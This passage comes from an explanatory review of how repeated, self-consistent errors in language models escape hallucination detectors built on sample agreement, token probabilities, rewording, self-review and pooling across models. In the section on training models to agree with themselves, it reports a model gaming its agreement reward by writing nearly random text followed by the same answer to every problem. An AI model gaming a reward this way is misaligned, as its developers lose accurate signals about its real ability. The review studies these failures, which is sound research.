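$$U(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i+\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the average entropy over the most likely candidates at each token of sample $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. Neither term requires the samples to differ in meaning.

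Among the single-cluster cases, hallucinations had a higher median TopK score than other answers on six of the seven sets. The exception was SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a supplied paragraph. The scores still overlapped a lot, with between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations in each set scoring below the median for the other answers. An uninformative score would put 50% of them there, so TopK ranged from quite useful to useless depending on the set.

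*DECK* (2026) calls errors "entrenched" when both methods miss them because the model repeats them and gives them high token probabilities. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests that dealing with persistent errors might require fact-checking against outside knowledge.

### Combining the signals

There are several ways to combine disagreement between samples with token probabilities, and not all of them can help with repeated errors. A method called CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about an answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples:

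$$U(y)=u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-s(y,y_i)\right]$$

If every sample is identical to the answer, each similarity $s$ is 1 and the sum is zero, so the score is zero no matter how unsure the model was about individual tokens. CoCoA can help only if the samples still differ somewhat in wording or detail.

Pawar and colleagues designed two other combinations, called Gated and Stacked. Gated uses semantic entropy when the samples form more than one cluster and otherwise uses a classifier trained on token probabilities. Stacked gives both kinds of evidence to a single classifier for every query. Both methods need examples already marked as right or wrong.

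The gain was large on some tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini's answers about finance and law, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for TopK and 0.76 for the best version of Stacked. The gain was smaller on the financial summaries, where semantic entropy scored 0.50, TopK 0.61, and the best version of Stacked 0.59.

Of 26 combinations of model and task set, Stacked was best or tied for best in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three, and a score based only on similarity between samples in one. Stacked was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 of the 26. But a single run is weak evidence for any of these rankings. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the same tasks a second time, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, well below chance. That drop is larger than most of the differences between methods.

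Pawar and colleagues also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates from 1% to 15%, because reviewers can handle only so many false alarms.

At the strictest false-alarm limits, 1% to 3%, TopK caught the most errors on the ambiguous questions and on those that combine facts. Stacked did best on finance and law and on the questions about a supplied paragraph, and Gated did best on the cheques. Allowing more false alarms changed the ranking on some sets, and CoCoA then caught the most errors on the ambiguous questions. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on finance and law, the supplied paragraphs and the cheques. It caught few more on the financial summaries or the long questions about regulatory documents, so reviewers would have spent most of the extra time there on correct answers.

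### Runs of false claims in long answers

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others, because the model bases each new sentence on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined how semantic entropy behaves in these runs of false claims, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search split each answer into claims and marked each one supported or unsupported.

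Unsupported claims tended to follow one another. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. The larger model made unsupported claims less often, but its rate rose by a larger factor after an unsupported claim.

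Chakrabarti scored each claim by comparing it with 25 other answers to the same prompt. An entailment model sorted these answers by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over the three groups. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28% to 34% lower than the first one in a run. The average fell from 0.37 to 0.26 nats in the smallest model and from 0.26 to 0.17 in the largest. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones.

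A lower score makes these errors harder to find only if the scores of supported claims don't fall in the same way. Chakrabarti measured only unsupported claims, so there is no AUROC, and he doesn't present the result as a comparison of detectors.

A low score is also ambiguous here, because the entropy is zero both when all 25 answers entail the claim and when none of them mentions it. If a model invents a job for someone and then adds an award for doing it well, the other answers are unlikely to mention the award. The entropy would then be low even though the model doesn't repeat the error across samples. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT counts missing support as a warning, so it would give the same claim a high score. The experiment is clearer evidence of a weakness in one way of scoring claims than of models repeating these inventions in every sample.

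### When a model favours one answer

Repeated errors are easiest to count on true-or-false questions, where samples can't differ in wording or detail. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT judge whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false. They counted a judgement as right if it matched the article's finding. They ran each prompt ten times, first on GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and then on GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

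The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses with ten matching answers | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Hypotheses with ten right answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Error rate when all ten answers match | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Share of all wrong answers that come from hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 59% | 70% |

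Agreement and the share of hypotheses with ten right answers both rose by 6.6 percentage points in a year, while the share with ten wrong answers didn't change. Since there were fewer errors overall, repeated errors made up a larger part of the remainder, as Tan and colleagues found in larger models. The number of right answers per hypothesis correlated at 0.77 between the two years, so ChatGPT tended to do poorly on the same hypotheses both times.

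In 2025, ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on 27.1% of the hypotheses, and on about half of these it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The article nevertheless treats the full 27.1% as evidence of unstable output. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek also stresses that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question.

Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers. With GPT-5 mini, this would have flagged the 13.2% of hypotheses on which the answers differed, where individual answers were wrong about 46% of the time. The error rate on the remaining hypotheses would have been 16%, only slightly lower than the 20% for a single answer without a check.

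The repeated errors probably come mainly from a strong tendency to answer "true". On hypotheses that the research hadn't supported, ChatGPT was right only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis may be true even though one study failed to support it, and that a supported one may be false, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right. But mistakes in the reference answers alone could hardly explain a rate so far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

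Agreement and accuracy are not very informative when a model leans this heavily towards one answer. If GPT-5 mini got 83.6% of the unsupported hypotheses wrong and only 20% of all answers were wrong, unsupported hypotheses can't have made up more than about 24% of the total. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been right at least 76% of the time, with perfect agreement. Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% accuracy to 60% by comparing it with a coin toss, but GPT-5 mini was at most about four percentage points more accurate than the program that always answered "true".

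## Why does a model give the same wrong answer every time?

All the samples for a question come from the same distribution, so a strong tendency in that distribution, like GPT-5 mini's tendency to answer "true", appears in nearly every one. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the distribution but doesn't show whether the most frequent answer is right. If a model answers "true" 95% of the time, ten samples give a rough estimate of that figure and a thousand give a close one, whether or not "true" is correct.

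### What samples can't distinguish

Suppose every text about a bridge gives 1931 as the year it opened. That year could be correct, or the bridge could have opened in 1932 and every later text could have copied a mistake in an early guidebook. A model's training text would be identical in both cases, so the same training would produce the same model, which would answer "1931" with the same probability whether or not that was the right year.

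Any check that accepts or rejects "1931" based on the samples has some probability $q$ of accepting it. The samples have the same distribution whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, so $q$ is the same too. The check errs with probability $1-q$ if the bridge opened in 1931 and $q$ if it opened in 1932, and these add up to 1. A check that is right 95% of the time in one case is therefore wrong 95% of the time in the other, regardless of how many samples or what formula it uses. Token probabilities and hidden states don't help, because they are also the same in both cases.

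Agreement is still useful in practice because the two cases aren't equally common. When researchers compare a model's answers with reference answers, they usually find that unanimous answers are right more often than the rest. That correlation doesn't come from the samples for the question at hand. It comes from other questions, for which somebody already had the right answers. The odds that a unanimous answer is right are

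$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and its samples all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right. If they all agree on only 10% of the questions it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right about 97% of the time. If they all agree on 90% of the questions it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, the same as without the check.

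The correlation between agreement and correctness can weaken when the questions move to a subject full of common misconceptions, when a new model replaces the old one, when the user lowers the temperature, or when training rewards agreement. A user can't detect this from the samples alone, because unanimous answers look the same before and after the change.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state the same condition mathematically in *Mind the Gap*. They had models rate their own answers and gave the highly rated ones more weight. This is certain to raise accuracy if the ratings correlate positively with correctness among the answers to each question. If the correlation is negative, they describe using a small set of checked answers to adjust the weights. Without checked answers, nobody could know that the weights needed adjusting.

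### Majority votes and the jury theorem

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for the chance that a majority vote is right. If each of $N$ samples is independently right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

For $p$ above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 as $N$ grows. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right.

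The theorem also works in reverse. If there are two options and each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 25 samples is right only about 15% of the time. With 101 samples, the figure falls to about 2%. Adding samples makes the vote more certain to pick the more likely answer, which here is the wrong one.

The usual objection to applying the theorem to real juries is that jurors influence one another. Samples are drawn separately, so they don't have this problem, but the chance $p$ that a sample is correct varies from question to question, and the user doesn't know it. Suppose that a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly nine times out of ten, and the other 20% only one time in ten. A single sample is right 74% of the time on average. If every question had $p=0.74$, a vote among 25 samples would be right more than 99% of the time. Because $p$ varies,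 the vote is right only about 80% of the time, and more samples can't raise that. The user can't tell the two kinds of question apart by the size of the majority either, because the samples split about nine to one on both.

### Detecting errors without examples of errors

A detector might do better with other information about the world. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether an endless supply of true statements would be enough.

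Their model starts from a list of possible statements and a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. Both lists may be infinite but must be countable, meaning their entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One of the worlds is the real one. They represent the language model as the set of statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world.

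At each step, the detector receives one more true statement. It can check whether particular statements would be true in particular worlds and whether the language model can produce them. Then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. To succeed, it must guess correctly at every step from some point onwards, whichever world is real, whatever the model can produce, and in whatever order the true statements arrive. Most of these conditions favour the detector, since every true statement arrives eventually, no supplied statement is false, and its time and computing power are unlimited.

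Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can succeed if and only if true statements alone are enough to work out which world is real. E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967, and in 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which it can be solved, which few collections of worlds meet.

An example of the kind Gold considered shows the difficulty. Take a numbered list of statements. In world 1 only the first is true, in world 2 only the first two, and so on, and in one further world they are all true. A language model that can produce every statement on the list hallucinates in every world except that one. Suppose the detector receives statement 1 over and over. This could be world 1, so the detector must eventually classify the model as hallucinating. The input then switches to statement 2 until the detector gives the same classification again, then to statement 3, and so on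 forever. Every statement eventually arrives, so they are all true and the model doesn't hallucinate, yet the detector has classified it as hallucinating infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues' illustration doesn't work. They take the true statements to be the multiples of an unknown whole number and claim that no detector can succeed. But the smallest multiple of a number is the number itself, so a detector that always picks the smallest number seen so far will eventually identify the unknown number, and therefore the true statements. Their theorem doesn't depend on this example.

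The proof first shows that any method for identifying the real world can be used to build a detector, which compares the model's statements with that world one by one. It then shows the converse, that a working detector can be used to identify the real world. The method goes down the list of worlds and discards any that lacks a true statement seen so far. The wrong worlds that remain contain everything that is true plus something false. The method runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a language model's output, and the detector eventually counts the false statements as hallucinations. In the long run, the first world on the list to pass both tests is the real one.

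The problem becomes easy if the detector receives every possible statement in turn, marked true or false. It then only has to check whether the model can produce any statement marked false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of worlds. Their proof assumes that the labels are correct and puts no limit on how many the detector needs.

The impossibility result concerns detectors that must eventually be right in every case, so it doesn't rule out one that is right most of the time. Its practical lesson is that a detector should learn from labelled errors, because true statements alone never show that some other statement is false. Tan and colleagues used labelled errors to train probes on hidden states, and the probes found many repeated errors that semantic entropy missed.

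### Misconceptions in the training text

A model learns to continue text the way its training text usually continues. If 90% of the passages about some fact contain the same error, a model that reproduces these proportions gives the wrong answer about 90% of the time. Ten samples will then often all repeat the error, especially at a low temperature.

Researchers can't easily establish how many repeated errors have this cause, because most developers don't publish their training text. Some errors have other causes, such as an encoder that loses a detail the answer depends on.

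### Post-training and the variety of answers

After training a model on a large body of text, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it more useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

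He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use a standard formula for the effect of such a reward. If the rewarded answers have probability $p$, then training fully on that reward changes it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ determines how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With $\beta=1$, a probability of 60% rises to 80%, then to 92% and 97% if the process is repeated. Real updates move only part of the way each time. All the other answers become less likely, so the samples become more alike even when the reward is accurate.

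Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems with reference answers. On a separate set of problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 26 percentage points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by only 10. The vote lost much of its advantage over a single answer, as one would expect if training made the samples disagree less. This result doesn't show how much variety post-training removes from commercial models, which go through many more kinds of training.

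More varied reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Llama model kept a wider range of reasoning than a Qwen model but improved less on new problems. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

### Training a model to agree with itself

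Some training methods directly reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the majority answer as the reference answer, and rewarded every answer that matched it. They trained on the test questions but did not use the real answers in training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on another set of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, however, the Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

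Part of such gains comes from the model giving its most likely answer more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 30% of the time on each of another 30, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the model has learned nothing new about any question and is now always wrong on the 30 it used to get right occasionally.

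He et al. prove that rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is right, provided that the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. He et al. also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong.

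Longer training can make the model much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to three sets of mathematics problems. At first, it improved about as fast as it did with reference answers. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned a near-perfect reward because its answers almost always agreed.

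The collapse follows from rewarding agreement among a model's answers. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns full reward, and on hard problems this can be easier to learn than solving them. Training on the 30 AIME problems alone did not cause this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few questions, the model soon settles on one answer for each. All its answers to a question then earn the same reward, so training no longer reinforces one answer over another.

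Because the collapsed model produces random text before its final answer, a check based on average token uncertainty would show high uncertainty, while a check that compares final answers would show complete consistency.

Later experiments showed similar limits. He and colleagues tuned four training settings for five kinds of internal reward, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a model with extra training on mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output.

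The model's starting ability also matters. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on majority answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.8% to 62.1% on one set of tasks, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on another. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that within a single set of problems, training improved results on some and worsened them on others, and attributes the losses to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

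Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. The second was to collect the majority answers once, from the original model, so that the model couldn't change its own targets. This kept training stable with similar results, although Wilson and colleagues found that fixed majority answers guided their model much less well than fresh ones. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a variant of majority training that also uses reworded versions of each question. Its votes stayed accurate on three models for which ordinary majority training declined sharply.

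External evidence can also come before agreement training. Rahman and colleagues made agreement training work on a Llama model by first training it on worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers.

### Why training on wrong votes can still help

TTRL's gains were too large for the simple calculation to explain fully. Some trained models did better with a single answer than the original model had done with a majority vote, so they must have improved on questions where the original model's majority answer was wrong.

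Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each update combines changes from a whole batch of questions. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong majority answers are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of the right ones add up.

They tested this by corrupting the rewards in different ways and measuring whether the update still pointed in the same direction as with correct rewards. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a partly opposite direction. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

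| Source of the wrong rewards | Share of answers with a wrong reward | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random changes | 20% | 1.01 |
| Changes to the longest right and shortest wrong answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| Changes to the longest right and shortest wrong answers | 31% | −0.13 |

Random mistakes did not damage the direction, but mistakes that followed one rule damaged it a lot. Wilson and colleagues therefore predict that training on agreement will fail where many questions share a misconception, though they tested only mathematics.

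Reference answers still gave better results on new problems. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with reference answers. Of 66 difficult problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training with majority rewards, although the model hadn't trained on them. These runs were far shorter than those that collapsed, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Errors from successive updates built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which was an early sign of trouble.

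Training on agreement also made agreement a less reliable guide to accuracy. At the start, the average share of answers that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The gap grew to 15 points when the model was rewarded for matching the majority, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it was rewarded for matching reference answers.

### Agreement across languages

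Agreement between answers is more informative if they have different weaknesses. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, applied this idea to 1,000 English mathematics problems without reference answers. The model translated each problem into several other languages and answered it 32 times in each one. Each answer's reward increased with the share of answers it matched across all the languages combined.

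After training, average accuracy on a set of 250 translated problems rose by 7.8 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15.1 points for one with 7 billion, and 21.7 points for one with 14 billion. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came in languages where it had been much weaker than in English. Its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 72.4% in Spanish and from 37.4% to 76.0% in Russian, but only from 78.6% to 81.8% in English. The model could already solve many of these problems in one language, and training helped it solve them in others.

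Some languages did not benefit. The same model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the smallest model lost about two points in English. Training lasted 160 updates, fewer than most of the single-language runs that collapsed, and higher temperatures sometimes made it unstable. If a model gives the same wrong answer in most languages, this reward also trains it to give that answer in the rest.

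## Does rewording the question, self-review or a second model expose a repeated error?

Translating a question changes the input, so it can reveal an error that appears in every sample for the original wording. Rewording the question in the same language may do the same. A user can also ask the model to review its answer, or ask a different model the same question. None of these steps adds evidence about the world, so they can expose an error only by producing a disagreement.

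### Rewording the question

Some errors depend on how a question is phrased. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model kept answering no when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" It gave 7 and 13 as divisors in one answer, and 7 and 19 in another. The same model correctly answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

Zhang and colleagues built a check that rewords the question. GPT-3.5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, discarded any it judged to differ in meaning, and answered the rest. It then compared each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original pair in meaning.

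On questions about prime numbers, the AUROC was 0.66 with ten ordinary samples and 0.99 with rewordings. On questions about whether any senator from a given US state had attended a given college, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to almost 1. But the researchers wrote the wrong answers in both sets themselves, and the right answer was the same for every question in a set. Every number was prime, so a model that called all numbers prime would have scored perfectly. On two sets of open questions, where the wrong answers came from GPT-3.5, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. These gains are useful but leave many errors undetected.

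Rewording the question is unlikely to expose an error that doesn't depend on its phrasing, as when every text about a bridge gives the wrong opening year.

A simpler variant leaves the question alone and changes the start of the answer. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, had GPT-3 answer again, starting with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the question set, 83% to 90% of right answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of wrong ones. The check needs only one extra answer, but GPT-3 was wrong so often that unchanged answers were still unreliable. On one set, 65.5% of its original answers were wrong. With "It must be", the phrase that best separated right answers from wrong ones on that set, about 43% of the unchanged answers were wrong.

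### Errors that survive every rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated errors that rewording can correct from errors that persist through every rewording tried. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions without supplying any source text, using up to 30 rewordings of each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one variation produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

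In the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample.

| Behaviour of the error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim, Gal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples switch between the right answer and wrong ones | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Samples vary, but all are wrong under every wording | Confabulation | Confabulation |
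| The same wrong answer appears in every sample under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Ten rewordings produced at least one right answer on 62% of the questions that the models had first got wrong. On another 36%, the models neither answered correctly nor expressed doubt. On the remaining 2%, they expressed doubt at least once but never answered correctly.

The 62% overstates how much rewording can help a user. An error counted as corrected if even one variation gave the right answer, and some variations changed only the sampling settings, so ordinary resampling might have corrected part of these errors. Luck also plays a role, since a model with a 2% chance of guessing right on each of 30 independent tries will succeed at least once 45% of the time. On a typical question in this group, Gemma was right under only 17% of the rewordings and Llama under 13%. A user who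 saw all the answers would see mostly wrong ones and would need the reference answer to tell which were right.

However, a single disagreement can be enough to detect an error. If each rewording independently has a 13% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of three rewordings will produce it 34% of the time, and at least one of ten will produce it 75% of the time. But treating any disagreement as a warning would also flag more right answers.

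The 36% is also not a rate of self-consistent errors, because the model may give a different wrong answer to each wording, and a check for disagreement could catch that.

When Kim, Gal and colleagues included among the variations an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I don't know", the share of errors that survived without any expression of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, and the share that survived with doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Such doubt might be a useful warning sign, but the percentages cover only questions that the models first got wrong. The warning would be much less useful if the instruction also produced "I don't know" on many questions they had got right.

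The researchers also tested seven existing detectors based on uncertainty, which missed about a third of the errors on average, whether or not a rewording could correct them. When existing correction methods flagged an error, they corrected it about 30% of the time if some rewording could also fix it, but only 4% of the time if none could. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected roughly 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix.

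### Asking the model to review its own answer

Self-review can catch a slip, such as a number copied wrongly from one line of a calculation to the next. It is less likely to help when whatever caused the wrong answer also leads the model to approve it. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, models rated their own answers less reliably when the errors were self-consistent.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied how often a model's review agrees with what it just produced. They call this "self-consistency", but it differs from agreement between samples. In each of their 12 tests, they ask a model to produce something with a given property, then ask the same model to judge or use it. In one test, the model has to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answer the new question. In another, it gives an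 example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid.

They ran these tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they adjusted the agreement rate $C$ for the rate expected by chance, $p$:

$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

If a review agrees with the original output 80% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, the adjusted score is 0.6. The score averaged 0.89 across the models for judging valid examples but 0.40 for "none of the above". In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, then judged that the line lacked some of them.

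Agreement between a model's outputs and its own reviews is measured without checking whether the outputs are right. To compare agreement with correctness, Mancoridis and Hitzig used clinical cases with mistakes that physicians had confirmed. For 440 combinations of model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated those mistakes. Models whose reviews agreed more with their own outputs made more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in the adjusted agreement score was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

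The evidence for this link is weaker than 440 observations suggest, because it comes from differences between only ten models. The link is just statistically significant after adjusting for this (p = 0.036). Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so a user can't use these scores to decide which of a model's answers to check.

The link also depends heavily on one test, in which the model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then reviews it. Many of the clinical mistakes were similar, such as sound general advice without a necessary safety warning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score well on some of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept. The study doesn't measure how many errors self-review catches, but it gives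 a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign that the work is right.

### Pooling answers from several models

Businesses already use one AI system to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 56% of respondents had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading.

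In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether pooling answers makes them more accurate. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, two GPT-oss models and two Qwen models. Each model answered each question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at temperature 1. Pooling the five models' answers at temperature 1 gave 125 votes per question.

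The questions all had two possible answers. There were 100 factual questions, 100 about whether a scenario makes sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The researchers compared five ways to choose an answer:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
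- weight each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer will be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while 20% know it isn't and expect most others to get it wrong. If the average prediction is that 92% will say Philadelphia, the rule selects "not Philadelphia" because it gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%.

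No rule consistently beat a single answer across the four sets. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80% of the time. The models' stated confidence followed agreement about as closely as correctness.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from pooling. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. On the factual questions, majority voting raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80% and changed the other four models' accuracy by at most about two points.

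When a question has only two possible answers, models that are wrong all give the same answer. Their votes therefore can't split, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe two-answer questions as the most favourable case for pooling. These questions also can't show whether models would converge on the same wrong answer if they had several to choose from.

The expert questions are also unusual, because Humanity's Last Exam excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly in testing. This favours questions with an answer that misleads many models, which partly explains why shared errors are common. Single answers from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The questions about future events have a different weakness. Single answers were right about half the time, and if the models were just guessing, voting wouldn't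 help even if their errors were completely independent.

The figures for the scenario questions are hard to reconcile. For three of the four models with published results, majority voting lowered accuracy by 23 or 24 points, for example from 62.5% to 38.9%. A drop that large is possible only if the samples split almost evenly on many questions. Near-even splits should often produce a different majority in a new set of samples, yet the most common answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The drop may therefore come from how the researchers scored the answers.

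The researchers tested whether models agree even when there is no correct answer by giving them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D for each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached 0.35 for some pairs of models. If both models in a pair chose the four letters equally often, they would have made the same choice 51% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Kappa already corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have responded to something in the strings in similar ways. Shared knowledge of facts can't explain this agreement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause.

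### How often do two models make the same mistake?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that allow many different wrong answers. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. This figure comes from few problems, because each model's most common answer was wrong on only about 5 to 33 of the 128.

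The 53% appears to conflict with a finding by Tan and colleagues because the two figures count different things. They found that Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. Those questions include ones that Llama answered correctly, whereas the 53% leaves out every problem that only one model got wrong. The 9.6% also counts only errors that Llama repeated consistently.

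An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample for each of 100 questions, and a second model gets 40 of those questions wrong. On 21 of the 40, or about 53%, the second model's most common answer is the same wrong answer the first model gave. It gives that answer in every sample on 10 questions, which is 10% of the original 100.

A second model can reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong even when it repeats many of the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model also gives unanimous right answers to 900 other questions, and the second agrees with it on 810 of these. If the user accepts only answers on which both models agree, 21 of 831 are wrong, or 2.5%, compared with 10% for the first model alone. If the second model shared 60 of the 100 errors, the figure would be 6.9%. In both cases, the user also sets aside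 90 right answers.

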